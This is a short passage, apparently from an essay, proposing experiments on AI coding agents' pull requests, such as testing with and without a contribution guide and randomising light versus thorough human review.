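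Testing the effect of the prompt takes fewer resources. The same agent could attempt each task with and without the project's contribution guide, and revise its patch after one round of review comments. If most of the quality rejections disappeared, the model could already meet the project's standards but had lacked the instructions. To test the effect of users' habits, a company could randomly assign agent pull requests to light or thorough review and record how long later changes to that code take. Repeating the trial with a cap on open pull requests would show how much of the trouble comes from reviewers having too much to read.
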